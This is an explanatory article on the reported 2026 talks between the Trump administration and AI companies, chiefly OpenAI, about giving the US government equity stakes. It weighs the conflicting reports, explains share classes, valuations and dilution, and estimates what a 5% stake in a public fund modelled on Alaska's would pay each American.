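# Trump administration talks on government equity stakes in AI companies, June 2026

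## The companies, officials and terms involved

In early June 2026, senior Trump administration officials were discussing with artificial intelligence companies whether the US government should own part of them. The Washington news outlet NOTUS broke the story on 4 June in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which relied on unnamed sources. President Donald Trump confirmed his interest the next day, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that the American public might become "a partner with the companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Nobody announced terms, and the size of any stake, which companies would take part and the legal means of transferring the shares all remained undecided.

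### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and an equity stake is the part of the company that a shareholder owns. Shareholders normally get a vote on who sits on the board and on large decisions such as mergers. They also have a claim on the company's profits, and on whatever remains after its debts if it closes. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote, so a person who owns a tenth of the company casts a tenth of the votes. Many technology companies don't follow that rule, which matters a good deal to a government considering a stake.

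SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has two classes of stock that give Musk a much larger share of the votes than of the ownership. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported from the company's May filing. Those percentages imply that he owned roughly half of all the shares.

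If the government had received Class A shares amounting to 5% of SpaceX, it would have cast about 1% of the votes on the same figures. The bylaws allow only shareholders who have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months to put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting. The government could have done so after six months, but Musk could have voted the proposal down alone.

Two further terms describe the ends of this range. A passive stake is a holding with no board seat and little or no independent voting power, so its owner gains if the company does well but has little say in how it is run. A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto specified company decisions, regardless of the share's monetary value. Readers can therefore tell very little about control from a figure such as "5% of the company" unless they also know the class of share and the conditions attached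 to it.

A dividend, in the ordinary sense, is a part of a company's profits that it pays to shareholders in cash. If the company reinvests its profits instead, shareholders can still gain, since investors may pay more for the shares later. SpaceX expects to pay no cash dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Business Today (2026). Its shares nevertheless rose 19% on 12 June, their first day on the stock exchange, from the offer price of $135 to $160.95 that evening. Shareholders receive such a gain in cash only when they sell.

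One of the people who spoke to NOTUS suggested the most popular use for the shares, a dividend payment to every American household. Here "dividend" means a cheque from a public fund. If the companies pay no dividends of their own, the fund must sell some of its shares or get the cash elsewhere. Steady sales would shrink the fund unless the remaining shares rose in value fast enough to make up for them.

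The talks centred on voluntary cession, in which a company gives shares to the government without payment and without being legally required to. If a company with 95 shares creates five new ones and gives them to the government, the government owns 5%, the company spends no cash, and each earlier shareholder's stake becomes 5% smaller. This reduction, called dilution, affects founders, employees and earlier investors, which is one reason a chief executive's enthusiasm does not guarantee a deal.

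A government would usually hold such shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests in shares and other assets for public purposes. Norway's invests the country's oil and gas revenue. Alaska has a smaller state fund that pays residents a yearly sum. By June 2026, foreign funds of this kind already owned shares in American AI companies. Singapore's GIC had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round. Temasek, also owned by the Singaporean state, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These investors had bought their shares, though, and their governments do not regulate AI in the United States.

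### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2026

Three frontier AI companies, meaning developers of the most capable AI models, were planning initial public offerings (IPOs) that summer. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Before an IPO, shares have no daily market price, so a company's valuation is the share price investors paid in its last private funding round multiplied by the number of shares. A "post-money" valuation includes the cash raised in that round, while a "pre-money" valuation excludes it. Press reports mix the two, which explains some of the disagreement between published figures.

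OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion after its March funding round. That is a post-money valuation, meaning it includes the $122 billion of new capital that OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March; without it the company was valued at $730 billion. OpenAI described the new capital as "committed" and had not received all of it. Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that, more than a quarter of the round, depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, four days after the first report of the share talks.

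Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had overtaken it by then. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud-computing companies had promised earlier. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives a figure of $900 billion, which matches the same round without the new money. Anthropic was ahead on either basis, at $965 billion against $852 billion with the new money and $900 billion against $730 billion without it.

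On 1 June Anthropic sent US securities regulators a confidential draft of its IPO documents, which lets them review its finances before the documents become public. Anthropic (2026) said in its notice that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). One per cent of Anthropic was worth a little under $10 billion at the May valuation and $15 billion at the November valuation.

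xAI is the awkward member of the group, because by June it was no longer a separate company. SpaceX had acquired it with effect from 2 February 2026. People familiar with the deal put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX then listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. It raised some $75 billion, the largest IPO in history, and ended the day with a market value above $2 trillion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). A market value of this kind covers every share, including the ones just sold, so it too includes the new money.

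It is hard to say how much of that $2 trillion came from AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) calculated in early June that SpaceX was renting out well over half of xAI's computing capacity, with Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million. He concluded that xAI had "no AI business today". That is harsh, because xAI still developed its own models, but the rental contracts lend it some support. A government that took ordinary SpaceX shares to get a stake in xAI would mostly have acquired a stake in rockets and satellites.

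Analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that SpaceX was worth $780 billion, well under half of what the market paid, based on the cash they expected it to earn in future, discounted to today's value. SpaceX had lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of the year, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also been spending more cash than they took in. A government that accepted shares in any of these companies would have been betting on future profits.

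Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026), published on 9 June, put the combined value of the three companies at about $3.6 trillion. That total adds two private valuations to the value SpaceX was then hoping for. One per cent of it is $36 billion, or a little under $300 for each of roughly 130 million American households. That would be a one-time payment, and possible only if all the shares sold at those prices. A stake would have to be many times larger to change a family's finances.

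### The officials and Sam Altman

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the department that manages the federal government's money, taxes and debt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran the department that had negotiated the government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel. His department also administers export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreign persons or countries. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", remained an ally of Trump but publicly warned against government ownership of AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had pitched the idea of government stakes to Trump in early 2025, and was in Washington meeting lawmakers and White House officials the week the story broke.

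### Why the question arose in June 2026

The IPOs were the immediate occasion. They were expected to turn private holdings into enormous and very visible fortunes, and the first did so within days, when SpaceX's listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares after an IPO, but that helps only people who already have savings to invest. OpenAI had widened its ownership slightly in its March round by taking money from individual investors through banks for the first time. They supplied just over $3 billion of the $122 billion. In April it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth.

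The IPOs came as the public was turning against AI. The best evidence is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55%, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm is too large to put down to sampling error.

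Seventy per cent of respondents thought advances in AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Among those in work, 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. A payment to every household addresses the fear of fewer jobs overall better than the fear of losing one's own, because it spreads money across the whole country but does not replace anyone's wage.

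Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, were a local target for the discontent. Americans opposed having one built in their community by 65% to 24%. Among the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Local resistance was already holding up construction the companies depended on, and according to the Miami Herald, the building boom had driven up household electricity prices a few months before the November midterm elections. Both the companies and the White House therefore had reason to want something they could offer voters.

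The Quinnipiac University poll most clearly shows demand for regulation, with 74% saying the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It is less clear whether voters wanted shares. Public ownership might satisfy some of that 74% and alarm others, depending on whether they expect the government to police companies more or less closely when it has money in them.

Other proposals relied on taxes instead of government equity stakes. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in late May to overhaul the tax code so that Americans would share in AI's economic gains, Transformer reported. In South Korea, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested paying a "citizen dividend" out of the extra tax revenue from the AI boom, which had lifted the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix to trillion-dollar valuations.

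## What was reported and who was in the talks

OpenAI is the only company named in the June reports as being in talks about giving shares to the government. Trump said he had spoken with all the big AI companies, and many headlines repeated his claim. But a person familiar with Anthropic's dealings with the government denied that it had discussed equity, Nvidia's chief executive said he'd had no such conversation, and the other companies were unenthusiastic about the idea or didn't comment. The reporting on Sam Altman's role is solid for a story based on unnamed sources, but the reporting on everyone else is much weaker.

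### The first reports

In NOTUS's 4 June story, three people who knew of the talks described preliminary discussions between senior officials and major AI companies. Two of them said Altman had pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had raised it with senior officials occasionally since then, including in recent weeks. Only one mentioned payments to households, and only one said Trump had remarked in private that taxpayers should benefit from AI. "A person familiar with the matter", who may or may not have been one of the three, said Anthropic was not discussing equity.

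The same people thought the lack of a clear legal route might stop the plan, and several warned that a deal might never come together. It was also unclear how far the talks had got. A White House spokesman declined to comment. OpenAI's spokeswoman pointed to the company's April policy paper without issuing a denial. NOTUS's report therefore described a chief executive who had been promoting the idea for over a year and some officials who were willing to plan around it.

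Other news outlets soon corroborated the part about Altman. The syndicated article in the Miami Herald cited its own source for the early-2025 pitch, who said Altman's proposal already resembled OpenAI's later recommendations, including the idea that OpenAI and other AI companies would jointly donate shares to start a fund. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times also confirmed the pitch. The four outlets may have shared some anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not deny the story despite having several chances to do so.

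On 5 June the newsletter Transformer summarised the news in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. It had no reporting of its own on the stakes and hedged with "reportedly". It gave a fuller list of the people Altman saw in Washington that week, including House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Bernie Sanders as well as administration officials and House speaker Mike Johnson.

Transformer also described the pitch more narrowly than NOTUS did, as OpenAI giving up its own shares. NOTUS's follow-up the same day, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*, reported that Altman had discussed shares of AI companies "including his own". The broader version fits the Miami Herald's source better and could explain the conflicting claims about who was in the talks. If Altman was proposing that every leading developer contribute, officials could have discussed stakes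 in "AI companies" with him alone, and the other companies could have first learned of the talks from the news.

### Trump's answers on Air Force One

On 5 June, a reporter travelling with Trump to Wisconsin asked whether he was considering government stakes in some AI companies, and Trump talked about the Intel deal instead. When a reporter later returned to the subject and asked whether he had spoken to Altman or any of the others, Trump said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and that officials were looking into it. He added, "I have spoken with all of them."

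The press gave conflicting accounts of which companies Trump meant. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes him as "naming OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI". Lichtenberg also attributed to him a statement about possible stakes in "AI giants like" those three. But the NOTUS follow-up reports that Trump did not respond to shouted questions about which companies he was including.

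Neither version quite matches the full text in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), which comes from the transcription service CQ Factbase. A reporter asked which companies would be at the meeting Trump had just announced, and Trump said, "All of them. All the big ones." The reporter then suggested Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Elon Musk. Trump again answered "All of them" and said they would probably come to the White House the following week.

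The reporter supplied the three names, and Trump agreed to them. Nobody in the exchange mentioned xAI, although it was part of SpaceX by then. The question was about who would be invited to a meeting, and Trump did not say in that exchange that the government wanted shares in Anthropic or SpaceX. Presenting the three names as his list of targets overstates what he said.

It is less clear what Trump meant when he said he had "spoken with all of them." He was answering a question about equity stakes, so the natural reading is that he had discussed stakes with every company. But he could have meant only that he talks to the heads of all these companies, which is more consistent with their denials. He gave no details of any conversation that would show which he meant.

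When a reporter brought up Sanders's plan for public ownership, Trump replied, "I've been talking about it for the last year," without saying to whom. He confirmed that he was interested and that the idea wasn't new to him. The reporter had also asked about Altman by name, but Trump said nothing about Altman's pitch. NOTUS took the remarks as confirmation that Trump had been discussing the idea with tech executives for more than a year, which reads too much into them.

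He was just as vague about the terms. Asked whether Americans would receive dividends, he said "We'll see," then said the arrangement would make them rich. His political reason for it was that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. The exchange appears in the government's compilation of presidential documents as *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026), which lists artificial intelligence among its subjects.

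A day later, *Trump*, an article by the news site Axios, reported that people in the industry who favoured the idea had "kicked around" stakes of 1% to 5%. The article didn't attribute the range to anyone in particular, and it was what supporters would accept, not an offer. It also reported that the president's sudden enthusiasm had surprised technology chief executives, which was the first reason to doubt his claim to have spoken to them all.

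### The meeting that nobody had scheduled

Trump had said on the plane that he had "a meeting scheduled" with all the companies. Four days later, the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reported that, according to White House officials and people in the industry, no meeting had been scheduled. Four people familiar with the matter also said that certain AI companies had taken no part in the conversations Trump described.

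The article misquotes Trump as talking about "leases" for the American public. The transcript, NOTUS, Axios and the Miami Herald all have "pieces", and the mishearing makes part-ownership sound like a rental. The article also refers to "the meeting the president held last week", which contradicts the rest of the article and is presumably a slip. Neither mistake affects the central finding, which rests on accounts from several people inside and outside the government.

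An industry source told the Washington Examiner that Trump had probably had "one conversation with one guy", which had grown into a claim about the whole industry. Several sources thought the guy was Altman, and that he wanted the government as a shareholder because it would then be reluctant to let OpenAI fail. One of them, who worked in the industry, said OpenAI wanted some government support so that it didn't "go belly up".

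A former senior Trump aide told the paper that the announcement was an "opening move". By the aide's account, Trump tries to make a meeting happen by announcing it before anyone has arranged it. Executives who might have ignored a private invitation now have to decide whether to snub the president in public. The aide thought they would eventually attend, because they would never have a president friendlier to AI and because Trump could "turn off the money" if they refused.

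Neither the industry sources nor the aide was neutral. People at companies that don't want to give up shares have an incentive to describe the talks as a single conversation with a rival, and to suggest that the rival is in financial trouble. The aide's theory is hard to disprove, because a meeting would count as evidence that the tactic worked, while the lack of one could be explained by saying the executives haven't been persuaded yet.

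The two accounts could both be true. Trump may have exaggerated a conversation with Altman and then found the exaggeration useful for pressuring everyone else. But the facts as of 9 June better support exaggeration, because he had said the meeting was already scheduled and his own officials said it wasn't.

Trump repeated the promise the next day but was less specific about the date. At the Oval Office signing of an immigration enforcement bill, a reporter asked him when he would meet technology executives about government stakes in AI companies. Trump replied that he would see "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He said they were discussing "giving back something to the public" and that he thought the companies would agree.

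*Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (Erickson, Hunnicutt and Rozen, 2026), the Reuters report on the event, described Trump's answer as an "apparent reference" to government stakes. That is more cautious than necessary, because the reporter had asked explicitly about stakes. But Trump's answer also left him room to settle for something else, since a company can give back to the public without handing over shares. A White House official would not tell Reuters who would attend.

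Within five days, the timing of the meeting had gone from "probably next week" to "very shortly". The guest list had also changed. There are not 12 or 15 American developers at the level of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a meeting of that size would presumably have included chipmakers, cloud-computing companies and others whose shares had not been part of the original story.

The news outlet Semafor reported that the meeting had not happened by 17 June. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models on 12 June, and Semafor's reporter thought any gathering would now be tenser. Senior officials did meet Anthropic the following Monday, but that meeting was to discuss the controls.

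The White House hosted AI companies again in early August, but this event was separate from the one Trump had promised. The guests were employees rather than chief executives, and the subject was testing. *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (Schwartz and Palazzolo) cited five people familiar with the plan in reporting that the administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to review a voluntary procedure for submitting new models to the government before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the session went ahead on 4 August.

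Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were with Trump at the G7 summit in June, and Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late September. It is unclear whether Trump ever held the wider meeting about giving something back to the public.

### Which officials took part

For the first two weeks, reports named no one on the government side of the talks except Trump. Semafor's 17 June report was the first of these to link cabinet members to competing plans. Citing people familiar with the talks, it said Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund.

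This shows that two of the most senior people in the administration had thought about what to do with the shares, but not that either had asked a company for any. Semafor described discussions among officials, all before the export controls, about how to structure possible stakes. It reported that the talks were at an early stage and that no decision had been made. The White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department did not comment.

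Transformer's 5 June issue reported that ten administration officials might together hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock. A gift of new SpaceX shares to the government would have diluted those holdings. Transformer did not connect the ten officials with the discussions about government stakes, so this is only a possible conflict of interest.

People outside the administration did not agree on whether the government would pay for its stakes. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, told Semafor that AI companies needed federal legislation and guardrails, and that he didn't think the answer was "infusing cash in them". He was objecting to the government buying shares, but under the plan NOTUS had described, companies would give them away. Trump often answered questions about AI stakes by talking about Intel, which probably added to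 the confusion because Intel received government money as part of its deal.

### What each company said

**OpenAI.** Altman's contacts ran from his early-2025 conversation with Trump to the week the story broke. OpenAI officials said Altman had come to Washington to promote cooperation between companies and government on AI. They wouldn't say whether the meetings would include calls for a public fund, according to the Miami Herald. The company declined to comment to the Washington Examiner and did not comment to Semafor. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea of each leading AI company giving the government 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

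Anthropic's position was the most consistent of any company's. On 4 June, a NOTUS source ruled out equity talks. A person familiar with the company's government dealings later told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic spoke to the administration regularly, including about that month's executive order on security, but had not entered into "any conversations around equity". In early July, another unnamed source told Reuters the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

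None of those three denials came from a named person. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), an article from October, makes them sound firmer, reporting that both Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake. Even so, three newsrooms heard the same thing over a month, and the only contrary account was Trump's "all of them". It is reasonable to believe the denials for the period they cover, which ends in early July.

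Anthropic did have some sympathy for the general idea. Semafor reported that a policy framework the company published in June touched on sovereign wealth funds and on accounts that would give people capital of their own. Its position seems to have been roughly to support a public fund in principle without offering to contribute its own shares.

**SpaceX and xAI.** xAI declined to comment to the Washington Examiner. The only evidence in these accounts linking Musk's companies to the talks is that Trump agreed when the reporter on the plane suggested Musk as a guest. The Examiner's article appeared three days before SpaceX's stock market debut. American securities rules limit what a company can say publicly around an IPO, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing for one. This may be partly why so much of the companies' side came from unnamed people.

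Semafor reported on 17 June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had "turned a cold shoulder" to the idea of government stakes within the past week. Their reaction does not show whether anyone in the administration had approached them. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters on 10 June.

Google, one of the largest AI developers, also did not immediately respond to Reuters. No source in the June coverage said whether the company was in the talks.

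Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that he had not "had a dialogue" with the White House about the proposal. This is the only denial from a named person. Nvidia mainly supplies chips to AI developers rather than developing AI itself, so it might not have been among the companies considered for a government stake. But Huang would be an obvious choice for any meeting of the industry's 12 or 15 most important executives.

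Trump's claim to have spoken with "all of them" is not credible if he meant conversations about stakes, because it conflicts with Huang's on-the-record statement, the denials on Anthropic's behalf and the accounts of the Washington Examiner's four sources. The original NOTUS story opened by saying that officials were talking to "major artificial intelligence companies". That may still be right, since a second company could have taken part without anyone finding out, but nobody has identified one.

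An industry lobbyist told Semafor that companies paying "lip service" to the plan would make no real effort to bring it about, because "it all falls apart" under a little pressure-testing. Semafor's reporter also thought a stake would probably never materialise, but expected Trump to keep asking and noted that companies find it hard to refuse him.

### Trump's position after June

In an Oval Office interview on 2 July, published as CNBC's *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), the presenter Joe Kernen asked Trump whether OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake was true, whether it was possible, and whether he would like other AI companies to do something similar. Trump answered none of the three questions. He began, "Well I did something with Intel," and then described that deal and the gain he believed the government had made on it. Kernen then moved on to Chinese AI.

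Trump's answer was neither a confirmation nor a denial. On Air Force One, he had also answered the first question by talking about Intel, then expressed interest in AI stakes a few minutes later when a reporter asked again. But in the interview he was not ready to endorse a specific offer, even when a friendly interviewer asked him about a specific number.

By the autumn Trump sounded less committed than he had in June. TIME's Eric Cortellessa and Sam Jacobs interviewed him at the White House on 28 September, the day after the dinner with Amodei. They asked whether he would nationalise the leading AI laboratories, and he said no. When they asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan quoted the reply in an article that appeared when TIME published the interview on 1 October.

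In June Trump had told reporters that officials were "looking" at the idea and that he expected the companies to agree. On each of these occasions, from the plane to the TIME interview, a journalist raised the subject first. He described taking shares in OpenAI or Anthropic as something he could maybe do, which suggests he did not yet have an agreement. Nearly four months after the first report, and well over a year after Altman's original pitch, the government had still not agreed on a stake in either company.

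## OpenAI's proposal to give shares to a public fund

Altman's early-2025 pitch became more specific over the next year and a half. On 2 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that under the proposal OpenAI would give the fund a 5% stake, as would every other leading American developer. At OpenAI's March valuation, its 5% would have been worth about $125 per American.

### From the first pitch to the 5% figure

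Altman proposed a similar fund in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. His "American Equity Fund" would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and make payments to all adult citizens. Two years of that tax would have taken about as much of each company as the 2026 proposal, and the tax would have continued after that. By early 2025 the proposal was for a donation instead of a tax, if the Miami Herald's source described the pitch to Trump correctly.

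OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), did not specify how the Public Wealth Fund would get its money. In the passage NOTUS quoted, it left policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to "seed" the fund, so they could have used a tax, a cash contribution or a gift of shares. The fund could then invest in "diversified, long-term assets", meaning both AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and pass the returns to citizens. The paper did not commit OpenAI to any of its ideas, which the company described as "intentionally early and exploratory".

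If machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, and people who live on wages fall behind. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes this case for spreading ownership. In the United States, the richest 1% already hold nearly a third of the wealth and the poorer half about 2.5%, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

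In July, two people familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that OpenAI and the other leading developers would each put 5% of their shares into a shared vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Altman had discussed this with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. After more than a year, the talks were still "conceptual", and the plan might require an act of Congress. The fund was also narrower than the one proposed in April, because it would at first own only shares in AI developers.

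The 5% figure comes from a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify, according to GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* also takes the figure from the Financial Times, but it cites a person familiar with the matter who said "very preliminary" conversations were taking place. The existence of the talks is therefore better supported than the 5% figure, which was at the top of the 1% to 5% range that people in the industry had been discussing a month earlier.

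Altman added to the doubt on 9 July, when he told CNBC that there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports of a 5% offer. Smillie (2026) wrote in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman "appeared to push back". The remark doesn't support a much stronger reading, because he could have been disputing the percentage, the terms or the suggestion that OpenAI had made a formal offer.

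OpenAI's next public step concerned the April paper rather than the stake. On 17 August, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it announced grants to 14 projects run by independent organisations to test and challenge the April paper's ideas.

### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

Alaska owns the oil beneath state land, including the Prudhoe Bay field. Companies that extract it pay the state a royalty, a share of the value of what they produce. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of this mineral income to go into the Permanent Fund. A state-owned corporation invests the money in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. The state can spend the investment earnings but not the principal, the money paid in.

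State law lets the legislature withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, calculated over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of a single good or bad year in the stock market on the state budget. If the fund earns more than 5% a year plus inflation over the long run, it keeps growing even after the withdrawals.

The legislature then divides the withdrawal between public services and an equal dividend for every eligible resident. An older law ties the dividend to the fund's earnings, but since 2016 Alaska's politicians have in practice chosen the amount in each year's budget, so it varies a great deal. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the bill text published by Sanders's Senate office, and $1,000 in 2025, according to Patterson and Mallaby. Most of the nearly $4 billion withdrawn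 in 2025 went to the state budget, while dividends for the roughly 600,000 people who qualified cost about $600 million.

An American AI fund could easily copy Alaska's withdrawal rule and equal payments, but its income would be much harder to copy. Alaska receives royalties because the state owns the oil, and a company that stops paying loses the right to extract it. The federal government doesn't own OpenAI's models or the computers it runs. In his bill, Sanders tries to justify an equivalent claim on the grounds that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Altman's plan doesn't depend on the public being owed anything, so the shares would be a gift and OpenAI would have no duty to give more.

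A royalty is also paid in cash every year, and it depends on production rather than profit, so Alaska gets paid even when an oil company is losing money. Shareholders don't have that protection. Fortune (2026) asked how the government would earn income from AI companies that are "high-growth and cash-hungry". To raise cash in 2026, a fund holding OpenAI shares would have had to sell some of them to private buyers, because the company was not listed on a stock exchange.

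The fund could sell its AI shares gradually and buy a broad mix of investments, as the April paper suggested. That would make it safer and more like Alaska's fund. But the public would then own less of the AI companies if they became enormously valuable, which would defeat part of the plan's purpose. Patterson pointed out that a government sale also tends to push down the share price, because other investors read it as a bad sign.

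A tax on AI companies would resemble an oil royalty more closely than a gift of shares would, because it would bring in cash every year and the companies couldn't decide to stop paying. According to GMA Network, Anthropic has floated a "digital dividend", which would use taxes on the AI sector to fund payments to Americans.

### What the stake would be worth to each American

Five per cent of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million residents. If the fund paid out 4% a year, a little less than Alaska's ceiling, each resident would receive about $5 a year. Alaska's fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025 for about 740,000 residents. That is more than $100,000 per resident, over 800 times the $125.

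Contributions from other companies would help less than one might expect. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion at its May valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A 5% stake in SpaceX, which was worth roughly $2 trillion after its first day of trading, would have added $100 billion.

Mallaby calculated the payout from a much larger stake, 5% of the 12 biggest American companies involved in AI, including Apple. It came to a little under $20,000 for each citizen under 18. There are about 73 million Americans of that age, so his total must have been about $1.4 trillion. The last row of the table shows the same sum divided among the whole population.

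| Companies giving 5% | Value of the shares | Per resident | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $91 billion | $267 | $11 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $191 billion | $561 | $22 |
| Mallaby's 12 companies | about $1.4 trillion | about $4,100 | about $165 |

Paying every American $1,000 a year at the 4% rate would take a fund of $8.5 trillion, ten times OpenAI's value in March. Mallaby rightly thought that even his version for children would not make up for a serious loss of career prospects. A cheque for $165, let alone $5, would do little for someone who loses a $60,000 job to AI.

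The best reply is that the shares could grow in value. According to Deutscher, OpenAI hoped that going public would take its valuation to $1 trillion, which would raise the stake's value from $125 to $147 per person. If the company became ten times as valuable as it was in March, the stake would be worth $1,250 per person and could pay $50 a year. OpenAI would have to be worth about $170 trillion, more than five times the annual output of the American economy, for its 5% alone to support $1,000 a year. It would be odd to design a safety net that works only if AI transforms the economy, though people who expect that might not rule out such a valuation.

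### Who would bear the cost

OpenAI could issue new shares, or existing shareholders could give up some of theirs. The method determines whose stakes would shrink. The July reports said that companies would contribute 5% of their equity but did not say how.

Suppose OpenAI had a billion shares worth $852 each. To give the government 5%, it would have to issue 52.6 million new shares, which would be 5% of the new total of 1,052.6 million. In general, a company with N shares must issue N × s ÷ (1 − s) new ones to give away a fraction s of itself. The company would still be worth $852 billion, so each share would fall to about $809, and an employee with $1 million of stock would lose $50,000 on paper.

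Ordinary fundraising also dilutes shareholders, but it brings the company cash, which a donation of shares would not. Investors in the March round were promised about 14% of OpenAI in return for $122 billion, so earlier shareholders ended up with a smaller part of a company that had received, or was due to receive, $122 billion more.

Existing shareholders would break even if the government's stake raised OpenAI's value by about 5.3%, or $45 billion. An investor who believed that the stake would bring in government contracts or prevent a hostile law might find that increase plausible, and would then have a financial reason to vote for the gift.

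If an existing shareholder donated shares instead, the total number would stay the same and nobody else would be diluted. The obvious donor is OpenAI's charitable foundation, whose wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares. The Financial Times, as quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), put the foundation's largely unspent funds at more than $200 billion, so donating a 5% stake in the company would use up about a fifth of them. The foundation's directors would have to justify the donation as serving its charitable purpose.

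Brad Gerstner, a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, was "encouraging founders/companies to donate shares" to all citizens, according to the same blog. His support for company donations is more impressive than his support for founder donations, because only a company's donation would cost him 5% of his holding.

### The motives attributed to OpenAI

OpenAI says it wants the public to share in the gains from AI. Altman's earlier actions give this claim some support. He published a more demanding plan in 2021, when OpenAI had no ChatGPT and no quarrel with Washington, and he took the idea to Trump more than a year before the controversies of summer 2026. The modest size of the gift weakens the claim, because a company mainly concerned with household incomes would presumably have asked for a tax or a much larger stake. However, a modest gift might be the most that OpenAI's investors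 would accept.

Investors who spoke to Axios thought the proposal read like a publicity stunt, meant to make it seem that the public could benefit just as AI threatened people's jobs. The plan would have been useful publicity before OpenAI's IPO. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in June, half of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

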